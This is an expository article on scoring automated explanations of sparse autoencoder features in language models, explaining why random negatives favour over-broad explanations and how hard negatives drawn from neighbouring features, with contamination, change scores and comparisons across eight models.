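# Hard negatives in scoring explanations of language-model features

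## How explanations are scored, and why random negatives favour broad ones

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe the internal units of another language model in plain words and to check those descriptions. An explainer model reads texts that activate a unit and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. A scorer model, given only that explanation, predicts which other texts activate the unit. Researchers take accurate predictions as a sign of a good explanation.

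How well a score reflects an explanation's quality depends on the texts in the test, especially those on which the feature is inactive. Testers commonly draw these inactive texts at random from a large corpus. Random texts are usually so unlike the active ones that even a far too general explanation separates the two groups. Hard negatives are inactive texts chosen because they resemble the active ones in wording, topic or internal representation.

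### Features and their explanations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a long vector of numbers, its activations. Interpreting these numbers one at a time works badly, because most of them are high in several unrelated kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the basic version. For an activation vector x the encoder computes

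z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The vector z holds one number per feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the training objective penalises large values of z as well as errors in x̂, so nearly all features are exactly zero on any given token. A feature's column in the matrix W_dec is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active.

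Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, too many for anyone to read through by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline to explain features automatically. They ran ten million tokens of text through the model under study and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 activating contexts, which are 32-token stretches of text where the feature fired at least once. They marked the active tokens and listed activation strengths after each text, then prompted the explainer for a short description of the common pattern. One resulting explanation was "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". The team estimated that explaining a million features this way costs about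 $200.

The feature fires on all 40 contexts, so the explainer has plenty of evidence about what the description must cover but very little about what it should exclude. If every context contains a certain word, an explanation that names only that word fits them all, even if the feature also requires something else.

### Detection scoring

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier that separates contexts where the feature fires from those where it does not. They do this because features are sparse. A feature is inactive in almost every context, so a predictor with only two outputs, zero for "off" and the feature's average strength for "on", could capture most of the variation in its activity.

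In detection scoring, the scorer sees the explanation and five contexts in shuffled order, and returns a list of ones and zeros. The prompt includes a few solved examples. In one, the explanation concerns the tight end position in American football, and the correct answer for a snippet about a defensive end is 0. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the true label of a context c as y(c) = 1 if the feature's activation is above zero at any token of c, and y(c) = 0 otherwise. The detection score in that paper is plain accuracy, the share of held-out contexts on which the scorer's answer equals y(c).

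Two related tests work at the level of tokens. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the feature fires on the marked tokens in a text. In simulation, the scorer predicts the activation strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

The research group EleutherAI described an early version of detection in a July 2024 blog post. This version used 50 activating contexts per feature, five from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 20 random negatives, which are non-activating contexts taken at random from the corpus. In their main tests, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts per feature.

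### From answers to scores

The scorer's answers sort the contexts into four groups. True positives (TP) are activating contexts that the scorer labels as activating, and false negatives (FN) are activating contexts that it misses. False positives (FP) are non-activating contexts that it labels as activating, and true negatives (TN) are non-activating contexts that it rejects. The usual scores are calculated from the sizes of these groups.

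| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of activating contexts that the explanation picks out |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of the contexts it picks out that really activate the feature |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of non-activating contexts that the scorer wrongly calls activating |
| Balanced accuracy | ½(recall + 1 − FPR) | Average of the accuracy on activating and on non-activating contexts; 0.5 is chance |
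| AUROC | computed from rankings | Probability that the scorer ranks a random activating context above a random non-activating one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance |

Balanced accuracy gives both groups of contexts equal weight even when their sizes differ, as in EleutherAI's test, where one group has 50 members and the other 20. AUROC is useful when the scorer expresses degrees of confidence. If the scorer answers only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so the arithmetic below applies to both.

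Precision behaves differently from the other scores, because it depends on how common activating contexts are. If π is the share of contexts that activate the feature, then

precision = π·recall / (π·recall + (1 − π)·FPR).

The share of contexts that activate the feature, π, is 0.5 in a test set with equal numbers of activating and non-activating contexts, but may be 0.0002 in a corpus. Paulo and colleagues write that detection measures both precision and recall, since it includes non-activating contexts. However, it measures precision on the test set, which can be very different from precision on the corpus.

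### A feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't"

Gao and colleagues describe a case from the first large study of this kind, which Bills and colleagues published in 2023. A unit fired at the end of the phrase "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" scored high under simulation. EleutherAI's post uses a variant that is convenient for working out what each test rewards, in which the feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

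Suppose, for illustration, that "stop" occurs in 1 context in 500, that the feature fires in 1 context in 5,000, and that the scorer applies each explanation without mistakes. A corpus of a million contexts then contains 2,000 with the word "stop", of which 200 activate the feature and 1,800 do not.

The explanation "the word stop" picks out all 200 activating contexts, so its recall is 1. It also wrongly picks out 1,800 of the 999,800 non-activating contexts, a false-positive rate of about 0.0018. Its balanced accuracy on random negatives is therefore ½(1 + 1 − 0.0018), or about 0.999. But of the 2,000 contexts it picks out in the corpus, only 200 activate the feature, so its precision is 10%. Computing precision on a test with equal numbers of activating and random non-activating contexts would not reveal this problem, because the result would be 0.998.

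A real test is even less able to distinguish the two explanations. Among 100 random negatives, the expected number containing "stop" is 0.18, and the chance that none does is about 84%. When none does, "the word stop" receives the same perfect score as the correct explanation. With 20 random negatives, as in the 2024 post, the chance of this rises to 96%.

Suppose instead that every negative contains "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, as in "bus stop" or "please stop the car". The explanation now wrongly matches all of them, so the false-positive rate is 1 and balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing.

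An explanation can also be too narrow. Suppose "stop after don't" has a recall of 0.6 because the other 40% of the feature's activating contexts have "won't" instead. The explanation never matches a non-activating context, whether or not the negatives contain "stop", so its balanced accuracy is ½(0.6 + 1 − 0) = 0.8 in either test.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision on the corpus | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, all negatives contain "stop" |
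|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| "the word stop" | 1 | 10% | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.6 | 100% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Of the two faulty explanations, the broad one scores 0.2 higher with random negatives, but the narrow one scores 0.3 higher with hard negatives. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also favours the narrow explanation when computed on the whole corpus, with 0.75 for "stop after don't" and 0.18 for "the word stop". The broad explanation would badly mislead someone who wants to know what the feature represents, though a user who only wants a first filter that misses nothing might still prefer it.

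Most practical tests lie somewhere between these extremes, since any automatic method of finding hard negatives will also return some easy ones. If a share h of the negatives is hard and the rest are random, the false-positive rate is a weighted average of the two rates, and

balanced accuracy = ½(recall + 1 − [(1 − h)·FPR_random + h·FPR_hard]).

For "the word stop", the score is about 0.999 − 0.499h, which gives 0.949 with 10% hard negatives, 0.874 with 25%, and 0.750 with 50%. The broad explanation scores below the narrow one only when h exceeds 40%. A test in which a quarter of the negatives are hard therefore still produces the wrong ranking, although it looks stricter and gives lower scores. A score on "hard negatives" also means little without knowing how many of them were actually hard.

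### Why rare features make this general

The example's numbers are typical in the respect that matters, since most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, as Paulo and colleagues point out in an appendix. Random non-activating contexts are therefore very diverse and unlikely to contain the token on which a feature fires, so they cannot show whether the feature fires on that token only in a particular setting or anywhere. The paper's conclusion lists the choice of non-activating examples among the things that need refinement. Gao and colleagues had already warned that the failure gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific.

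Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, derive the general relation. Let a unit be active on a share γ of all inputs. Let the explanation cover all of these and, in addition, p times as many inputs on which the unit is silent. Then

balanced accuracy = 1 − pγ / (2(1 − γ)), and precision = 1 / (1 + p).

For "the word stop", γ = 0.0002 and p = 9. For a feature active in 0.1% of contexts, an explanation that covers a hundred times too many contexts still has a balanced accuracy of 0.95, although its precision is 1%.

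The same paper runs two sanity checks on 18 evaluation metrics. One removes half of the inputs that a correct explanation covers, and the other doubles their number by adding random inputs. On an ideal unit, the removal lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25 points, however rare the unit is. The doubling lowers it by 0.056 points if the unit fires on 10% of inputs and by 0.0005 if it fires on 0.1%. Balanced accuracy therefore favours broad explanations of rare features, because it penalises adding wrong inputs far less than leaving out correct ones. AUROC shows the same pattern. F1 falls by a third of a point in both checks at every frequency.

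Random additions only roughly imitate a broad explanation, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested real broad explanations. For the output neurons of an image classifier, they replaced each correct concept with the next more general category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. F1 fell noticeably for more than 99% of the neurons, balanced accuracy for 65% and AUROC for 52%. The experiment used images, but the differences come from how each metric is calculated when the concept is rare, so they carry over to text.

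A lopsided score can also affect how people choose to write explanations. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from a feature's strongest activations with ones written from its whole range of activations. The first kind were narrower, rejected non-activating contexts better and missed more of the weak activations. For one feature, the narrow version described buffers as things that separate or protect, while the broad version added "buff" and the television character Buffy. The narrow version scored 0.74 on detection and the broad one 0.93. The broad version may well be better here, because the feature does fire on those words. But random text hardly ever mentions buffers or Buffy, so the broad version could lose almost nothing for contexts where such words occur and the feature does not fire, whereas the narrow version lost points for every activating context it missed.

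Measured scores are much lower than 0.999. The median detection score in Paulo and colleagues' standard set-up was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned explanations. Explanations are often vague, and scorers make mistakes. With random negatives, however, excess breadth explains little of the shortfall unless the explanation is so loose that it fits much of all text.

Some direct evidence suggests that explanations are often too broad. EleutherAI asked a model to write ten texts that fit a given explanation, then checked whether the feature fired on them. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, it did not. The post gives two possible reasons: the writing model may have been too weak, or the explanation may have left out context that the feature needs. Only the second would mean the explanation was too broad, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

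Random negatives are still used despite this. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) define detection as the AUROC for separating the most strongly activating contexts from random negatives. They varied the corpus, the sample of contexts, the explainer and the phrasing of the explanation, and found detection the most stable of four common scores. They say that their study concerns reliability, not validity. A score that gave "the word stop" 0.999 on every repetition would be perfectly stable even if that explanation were too broad.

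### Hard negatives as a remedy

One could keep the random contexts but use far more of them, with a score such as F1 that takes precision on the corpus into account, but this would be expensive. At a false-positive rate of 0.0018, a tester needs about 5,600 random negatives to see ten false positives. Paulo and colleagues report that detection costs $588 per 100,000 features with 100 contexts each. Using 5,600 contexts per feature would raise that to roughly $33,000. Gao and colleagues judged precision too expensive to measure for English explanations when GPT-4 does the simulating. They instead used short token patterns with wildcards as explanations, which a program can match against text with little computation. One of their examples has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. However, a token pattern cannot describe a topic or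 a tone.

Hard negatives save money in another way, by concentrating the test on contexts where a broad explanation and a correct one give different answers. The term comes from machine learning, where it originally referred to examples used in training. The data for a computer vision detector contain an overwhelming number of easy examples and a few hard ones, and developers look for the hard ones to train on. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) credits Sung and Poggio with introducing the technique, which was first called bootstrapping, according to *Representation Learning from Limited Educational Data with Crowdsourced Labels* (2020).

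The most similar use of hard negatives is in text retrieval. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained a model to compute vectors that place a question close to the passages that answer it. Training also requires negatives, which are passages that do not answer the question. The team considered random passages, passages that answer other questions, and passages found with BM25, a standard keyword search method, that share most of the question's words but lack the answer. Their best model combined passages that answer other questions with one BM25 passage per question. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) explains that random passages alone give poor results because the model tells them from the right passage too easily. Keyword search is biased towards exact matches of terms, so later systems took their negatives from the top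 results of the retriever being trained, as *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) summarises.

In scoring, negatives are used to test explanations, and no model has to be trained on them. They are also easier to verify than in retrieval. There, a passage that nobody has marked as relevant may still answer the question, and researchers have to filter such passages out. With an SAE, one can run the context through the network and see whether the feature fires.

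A score on hard negatives does not estimate precision on the corpus, however. Change the example so that "stop" without "don't" or "won't" occurs in only 1 context in 50,000. The explanation "the word stop" now has a precision of 91% and would serve most purposes well. On negatives that all contain "stop" its balanced accuracy is still 0.5. The test shows that the explanation puts the boundary in the wrong place, and gives no hint of how much text lies beyond it. A tester who knows what share s of all non-activating contexts the hard ones make up can correct for this:

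FPR on the corpus = s·FPR_hard + (1 − s)·FPR_rest.

In the original example, s is 0.0018, the hard rate is 1 and the rate on the rest is 0. The corrected rate is therefore 0.0018, the same as in the random test, and the precision is again 10%. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this kind of correction for tests that oversample strongly activating inputs.

A word search can find hard negatives for "stop", but most features have no such keyword, so a pipeline for millions of them needs an automatic method. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking contexts from other features with similar decoder directions, on the idea that such features fire in similar contexts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this, testing each explanation on up to 50 such contexts and 50 random ones. EleutherAI had earlier tried contexts from neighbouring features in an appendix to its July 2024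 post.

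## EleutherAI's test with contexts from neighbouring features

In July 2024 EleutherAI replaced the random negatives in its detection test with contexts that strongly activate similar features, and called this variant neighbour scoring. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance. But some of the new negatives probably activated the original feature too, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret.

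### Why a feature has close neighbours

The method relies on feature splitting. Where a small SAE has one feature for a concept, a larger SAE trained on the same activations often has several more specific ones. For example, a small SAE might have a single feature for "stop", while a larger one might have separate features for "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for bus stops and for orders to halt. These features add similar vectors to the reconstruction, so their decoder directions are roughly the same.

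Bussmann and Leask (2024), in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, measured how common this is. They trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2, then matched each feature in a larger SAE to the most similar feature in a smaller one. One pair, both firing on "with", had almost identical decoder directions, but a feature for "make sure" had no counterpart in the smaller SAE. About 65% of the features in larger SAEs repeated or refined something in the smaller one, and about 35% were new. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) likewise reports both finer-grained versions of old features and entirely new ones.

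Splitting is therefore common but not universal, and some features may have no close relatives. EleutherAI used each feature's ten nearest neighbours, however far away they were. These may be near-duplicates for one feature and only loosely related for another, so the test is not equally hard for all features.

### The procedure

1. Compare the decoder directions of all features. For features i and j with directions d_i and d_j, the cosine similarity is (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖). It is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.
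2. For the feature under test, take the ten other features with the highest similarity.
3. Collect the top ten activating examples of these neighbours and treat them as non-activating contexts for the original feature. EleutherAI does not specify whether it took ten from each neighbour, which would give 100, or ten in all.
4. Run detection scoring as usual, with these contexts in place of the random negatives.

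The first two steps need only the SAE's weights, so they take little compute even for a very large dictionary. Bussmann and Leask's reason for comparing decoder directions rather than encoder weights is that the encoder has to detect a feature while also limiting interference from others, whereas the decoder direction defines what the feature contributes once it is active. Two features with similar decoder directions may still fire on different texts, and some later tests choose neighbours by shared activations instead.

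EleutherAI does not name the subject model or the SAE for this experiment. Elsewhere in the post, it uses SAEs with about 131,000 features for GPT-2, and others for Llama-3 8B. Llama-3 70B is the post's default explainer and scorer, so EleutherAI presumably used it for both here.

EleutherAI reports that balanced accuracy dropped to about chance with contexts from the ten nearest neighbours and rose again with contexts from more distant ones. The team concluded that the explanations were not specific enough to distinguish very similar contexts. This would not be surprising, since the explainer sees only activating contexts.

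### Negatives that were really positives

The team cautioned that similar features often fire on the same examples and that it had not removed such cases. It put the results in an appendix for this reason. Suppose a neighbouring feature that fires on bus stops contributes the context "don't stop until you reach the bus stop", and the original feature fires on the first "stop". A scorer with the correct explanation says that the context activates the original feature, but the test counts this answer as a mistake.

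Such cases are probably common. Bussmann and Leask found that, for similar features, the cosine similarity of decoder directions correlates highly with how often the features fire together. They compared features from SAEs of different sizes, so the correlation within a single SAE could be weaker. If it holds there too, the rule that selects the hardest negatives also selects the ones most likely to be false.

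Some SAEs also contain near-duplicate features. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024), a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes "echo" features that seem to activate on similar inputs. Goodfire trained its SAE with a penalty on the sum of all feature activations, so two features at half strength are penalised no more than one at full strength. Echoes may be less common in EleutherAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which were top-K SAEs. These keep only a fixed number of features active on each token, so a duplicate uses up a place that another feature could fill.

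A reader commenting on Bussmann and Leask's post asks whether the features produced by a split are alternatives, of which normally only one fires, or components that fire together in varying mixtures. The reader suggests the days of the week as a test case, because they should end up as seven separate alternatives. Even true alternatives can be a problem for detection scoring, because it classifies whole contexts rather than tokens. "Open Monday to Friday" would activate both a Monday feature and a Friday feature, although no single token activates both. In Bussmann and Leask's largest SAE for GPT-2, about 44 features are active on each token. A context of 32 tokens therefore contains about 1,400 feature activations, so two related features could easily appear together.

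### How much contamination lowers the score

Let c be the share of borrowed contexts on which the original feature is also active. Take a perfect explanation and a scorer that applies it without mistakes. The scorer accepts every genuine activating context, so recall is 1. It also accepts the share c of the supposed negatives, correctly, but the test records these answers as false positives. Hence

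measured balanced accuracy = ½(1 + 1 − c) = 1 − c/2.

If 40 of 100 borrowed contexts activate the original feature, the perfect explanation scores 0.8.

The same reasoning works for an imperfect explanation. Let r be its recall and f the share of truly inactive borrowed contexts that the scorer wrongly accepts. Assume that the scorer accepts the contaminated contexts at the same rate r as other activating ones. The measured false-positive rate is then c·r + (1 − c)·f, and

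measured balanced accuracy = ½ + (1 − c)·½(r − f).

Without contamination the score would be ½ + ½(r − f). Contamination therefore multiplies the score's distance from chance by 1 − c.

| Share c of borrowed contexts that activate the original feature | Measured score if the clean score is 1 | If the clean score is 0.8 | If the clean score is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.875 | 0.725 | 0.575 |
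| 50% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.525 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A measured score of 0.55 could come from a mediocre explanation with 50% contamination or a perfect explanation with 90%. If EleutherAI's explanations had a clean score of 0.8 on these contexts, contamination would have to be 83% to lower the measured score to 0.55. That is possible if most neighbours are near-duplicates, but it seems high for ten different features.

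The assumption of equal acceptance rates may not hold, because a scorer may accept contaminated contexts more readily than genuine positives. The borrowed contexts are the strongest examples of a closely related concept, while standard detection draws a feature's own activating contexts from its whole range of activation, including weak cases that scorers often miss. An explanation with a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.08 on inactive contexts has a balanced accuracy of 0.81. If the scorer accepts every contaminated context, 67% contamination is enough to reduce that score to 0.5.

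Contamination probably explains part of the fall, but it could explain all of it only if it affected most of the negatives. EleutherAI's conclusion that the explanations were too imprecise is plausible, but a result of "about chance" does not measure how imprecise they were.

Comparisons between explanations are more reliable than the scores themselves. On borrowed contexts that all contain "stop", the explanation "the word stop" scores 0.5 at any level of contamination, because the scorer accepts every context. The correct explanation scores 1 − c/2, where c is the fraction of negatives that are false, so it scores higher unless every negative is false. But at 80% contamination its lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, and a small sample could easily hide the difference.

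The remedy is to check each borrowed context and discard it if the original feature fires anywhere in it. EleutherAI left a scalable way of doing this to future work. A later comparison across eight models used only borrowed contexts in which the original feature was inactive.

### What the distance curve still shows

The scorer was more accurate on contexts from more distant neighbours, so the similarity between the two features must account for at least some of the difficulty. The borrowed contexts are all strong examples of some feature, and that alone might have led the scorer to make mistakes, for instance because they have an obvious theme. But this wouldn't explain the rise in accuracy, since contexts from distant neighbours are strong examples too.

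The curve could rise for two reasons. The contexts of more distant neighbours resemble the original feature's contexts less, so a vague explanation wrongly matches fewer of them. These neighbours also fire together with the original feature less often, so contamination falls. In the formula above, r − f and 1 − c both increase, and either increase alone would make the curve rise, so the curve can't be used to tell why similarity makes the test harder. Repeating the measurement after removing contaminated contexts would separate the two effects. Any remaining slope would come from the explanations or from the scorer's ability to apply them.

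Even so, the curve supports choosing negatives by decoder similarity. A tester can make the test harder or easier by taking negatives from features closer to or further from the original, without reading any text. EleutherAI still considered neighbour scoring effective for sparser dictionaries with more specific features.

### The 2025 paper and Goodfire's result

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Paulo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2024 post, suggested drawing counterexamples from neighbouring features, but they used random non-activating contexts for their own scores. Those scores therefore don't show whether an explanation distinguishes a feature from its neighbours.

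This also affects their comparison of dictionary sizes. For Gemma 2 9B, explanations of an SAE with 131,000 features had a median detection score of 0.74, against 0.70 for one with 16,000. The larger SAE's features may really be easier to describe. But a larger dictionary tends to split concepts more finely, and random negatives seldom test the resulting distinctions. A score using contexts from neighbouring features might show a smaller gain or even a loss.

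The appendix also claims that earlier work showed that a significant fraction of explanations cannot distinguish highly similar features. It cites one work by Juang and colleagues and another by McGrath, but the reference list gives the title and web address of the Goodfire post for both. Juang co-wrote EleutherAI's post, so the Juang entry was presumably meant to cite that post, which supports the claim, subject to the problem of contamination.

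McGrath's post, which Paulo and colleagues cite for their claim, reports the opposite. Goodfire trained an SAE on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had Claude write the explanations. For each explanation, the team found ten nearest neighbours "in embedding space", which most likely means features whose explanations have similar text embeddings. The team then gave a language model the explanation and four examples, one from the feature and three distractors, and repeated this ten times. According to the caption of the results chart, the pipeline "allows us to distinguish between even similar features". The text gives no accuracy figure. A later version of the post, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, contains the same statement.

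Goodfire's result does not refute EleutherAI's, because the two teams chose neighbours differently and Goodfire's scorer had an easier task. It had to pick the best match from four examples, exactly one of which was right, so a guess had a 25% chance of being correct. EleutherAI's scorer had to accept or reject each context without being told how many were activating. An explanation that fits all four of Goodfire's examples to some degree, but fits the true one best, would pass Goodfire's test, whereas in a yes-or-no test the scorer might accept all four.

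EleutherAI's post mentions text embeddings as another possible way to find counterexamples. The group later added a version of this to its software library, Delphi. *Automated Interpretability*, the library's documentation, describes a search for non-activating contexts that are close in meaning to activating ones.

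## Random and harder negatives compared in eight models

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a version of the neighbour test that, unlike EleutherAI's, kept only borrowed contexts on which the original feature was inactive. Using SAEs for eight language models, they scored the same explanations on random negatives and on these harder ones. Scores were almost always lower on the harder negatives, though usually still above chance. In a few comparisons between SAEs, the one that scored higher on random negatives scored lower on the harder ones.

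### The design

The eight models are GPT-2, three sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on a middle layer of each model, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. The dictionaries are small, with 3,072 features for GPT-2 and at most 16,384 for the larger models. Up to 64 features are active on each token.

They tested two groups of 100 features from each SAE. The first contains the features that most worsen the model's next-token predictions when each is set to zero. The second is a random sample of the features in use, so it represents the dictionary better.

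For each feature, the explainer saw up to 30 activating contexts, ten of them the strongest and the rest spread over the range of activation. It then wrote a one-sentence explanation. A context consists of a target token and up to 32 tokens before it. The test contexts came from separate articles:

- up to 50 activating contexts, again spread over the range of activation
- 50 random negatives
- up to 50 harder negatives, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires

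Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each wrote explanations and scored the other's. "Qwen explaining" below therefore always means that Mistral did the scoring, and the reverse. The scorer's answer for a context c is a number rather than a plain yes or no:

s(c) = log [ P(Yes | explanation, c) / P(No | explanation, c) ].

The score s(c) is positive when the scorer assigns a higher probability to "Yes" than to "No". Delisle and Tan ranked the contexts by s(c), computed an AUROC for each feature and averaged the AUROCs over the 100 features in each group.

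They do not specify how similar two decoder directions had to be, or whether "inactive" refers to the target token or to the whole context. If only the target token counts, the filter still lets through contexts like the earlier "don't stop until you reach the bus stop", where the original feature fires before the target token. Such cases could be common in a small dictionary. With 64 of 3,072 features active on each token, the average GPT-2 feature fires on about 2% of tokens. If its firings were independent, a feature with that rate would fire somewhere in about half of all 33-token contexts.

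### Results for random features

For random features in standard SAEs, the mean AUROC over the eight models fell from 0.79 on random negatives to 0.68 on harder ones when Qwen wrote the explanations, and from 0.76 to 0.68 when Mistral did. With 50 contexts in each group, the scorer compares 2,500 pairs of an activating and a non-activating context. It orders about 520 of these pairs wrongly at an AUROC of 0.79 and about 810 at 0.68.

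| Standard SAE | Qwen explaining: random | Qwen explaining: harder | Mistral explaining: random | Mistral explaining: harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, random features | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random features | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-9B, random features | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random features | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
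| Qwen-2.5-7B, most damaging features | 0.521 | 0.509 | 0.586 | 0.625 |

The scores lost 30% to 40% of their distance from chance. Contamination shrinks that distance in AUROC as it does in balanced accuracy, so it could cause the whole fall, but only if it affected 30% to 40% of the harder negatives and none of the random ones. More likely, much of the fall comes from explanations that also fit the neighbour's contexts, or from scorers that cannot apply fine distinctions.

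With random negatives, Gemma-2-9B's features seem easier to explain than GPT-2's, by 0.08 when Qwen writes the explanations and 0.06 when Mistral does. With harder negatives, the difference is less than 0.005 either way. Gemma's dictionary is almost five times as large as GPT-2's, which may be why the scores differ on random negatives.

Dictionary size may account for some of the apparent advantage of larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. AUROC rose with model size even for the random copies, which had learned nothing from text. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific features, which makes the scorer's task easier. If so, the gap between random and harder negatives could be wider still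 in dictionaries with 100,000 features or more.

The choice of negatives also affected the comparison between the two explainers. On random negatives, scores were higher with Qwen explaining for all eight models, by 0.035 on average. On harder negatives, they were higher for four models, lower for three and equal for one, and the averages differed by 0.002. Qwen's explanations may have been broader, or Mistral may have been better at rejecting unrelated text as the scorer. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because the scorer changed whenever the explainer did.

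### Results for the most damaging features

The most damaging features in standard SAEs were often hard to explain even with random negatives. For GPT-2, when Qwen wrote the explanations, these features scored 0.470 with random negatives, slightly below chance, and 0.411 with harder ones, so the scorer tended to rank non-activating contexts above activating ones. When Mistral wrote the explanations, the same features scored 0.665 and 0.629.

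The harder negatives gave the lower score in 63 of 64 comparisons, which covered two groups of features, two explainers and two kinds of SAE for each model. The exception was the most damaging features in Qwen-2.5-7B's standard SAE, whose score rose from 0.586 to 0.625 when Mistral wrote the explanations. When Qwen wrote them, the score for the same features fell from 0.521 to 0.509. Delisle and Tan give no interval for the rise, and it may be chance. If an explanation hardly separates a feature's contexts from random text, harder negatives can lower its accuracy only a little, so small chance differences between the two sets can determine whether the score rises or falls.

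### How negatives change a comparison between SAEs

The second kind of SAE, called a "bypass" SAE, is the paper's main proposal. In the middle layers of these models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction because of a few extremely large values, called massive activations. Delisle and Tan remove that direction from the activations before training and add it back to the SAE's output afterwards.

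With random negatives, bypass made the most damaging features easier to explain in GPT-2, the three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, for both explainers. This is the result given in the paper's main text. With harder negatives, it holds for both explainers only in the three Pythia models. The table shows the three cases in which the order of the two SAEs reversed, and one in which it did not.

| Most damaging features | Bypass and standard, random negatives | Bypass lead, with 95% interval | Bypass and standard, harder negatives | Bypass lead |
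|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mistral explaining | 0.715 and 0.665 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.092) | 0.619 and 0.629 | −0.010 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral explaining | 0.699 and 0.586 | 0.113 (0.064 to 0.158) | 0.621 and 0.625 | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Qwen explaining | 0.768 and 0.761 | 0.007 (−0.030 to 0.045) | 0.602 and 0.620 | −0.018 |
| GPT-2, Qwen explaining | 0.727 and 0.470 | 0.257 (0.196 to 0.313) | 0.633 and 0.411 | 0.222 |

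Delisle and Tan report intervals only for random negatives, so their results do not establish that the standard SAE is better on harder negatives in any of the three reversals. For GPT-2 with Mistral explaining, an interval as wide as the reported one would run from about −0.05 to 0.03. It would include zero and overlap with the interval for random negatives, so even the loss of the lead could be partly chance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an interval as wide as the reported one would run from about −0.05 to 0.04, entirely below the interval for random negatives. The lead therefore probably shrank, but either SAE could be ahead on harder negatives.

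The reported intervals also leave out the uncertainty from retraining the SAEs, because Delisle and Tan computed them by resampling features from a single SAE of each kind. Only about 5% of the 50 most damaging features in GPT-2's standard SAE have a close match in an SAE retrained from a different random start, compared with 73% for the bypass SAE. A second standard SAE would therefore contribute mostly different features to the test, and these might be easier or harder to explain.

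The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single reversal. Replacing random negatives with harder ones shifted the comparison towards the standard SAE in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and explainer. With Mistral as the explainer, bypass averaged 0.730 across all models against the standard SAE's 0.692 on random negatives, but 0.617 against 0.635 on harder ones. With Qwen as the explainer, bypass stayed ahead on average, but its lead fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The 16 combinations are not independent, because both explainers described the same features.

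This shift may reflect a stricter test for bypass features rather than broader explanations of them. The neighbours probably come from the same SAE as the feature being tested, in which case the harder negatives differ between the two SAEs. Qwen-2.5-7B's bypass SAE has 7,638 features in use and its standard SAE has 5,098, so the bypass features may have closer neighbours, which would make their test stricter. A tester could avoid this by collecting candidate contexts from both SAEs and using the same pool for each.

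With Qwen writing the explanations, Llama-3.1-8B's most damaging features scored higher in the standard SAE even on random negatives (0.835 against 0.742), and the gap nearly doubled on harder ones (0.780 against 0.599). Delisle and Tan found that the standard features which rebuild the dominant direction in Llama fire almost only on the special token that opens each text. Nothing comes before this token, so the model's activations on it are always the same, and a feature that fires on it once fires on it every time. Such features are easy to recognise, and the opening token can never be a harder negative for them. If many of the 100 features are of this type, the standard SAE's high score is weak evidence that explanations separate related concepts well.

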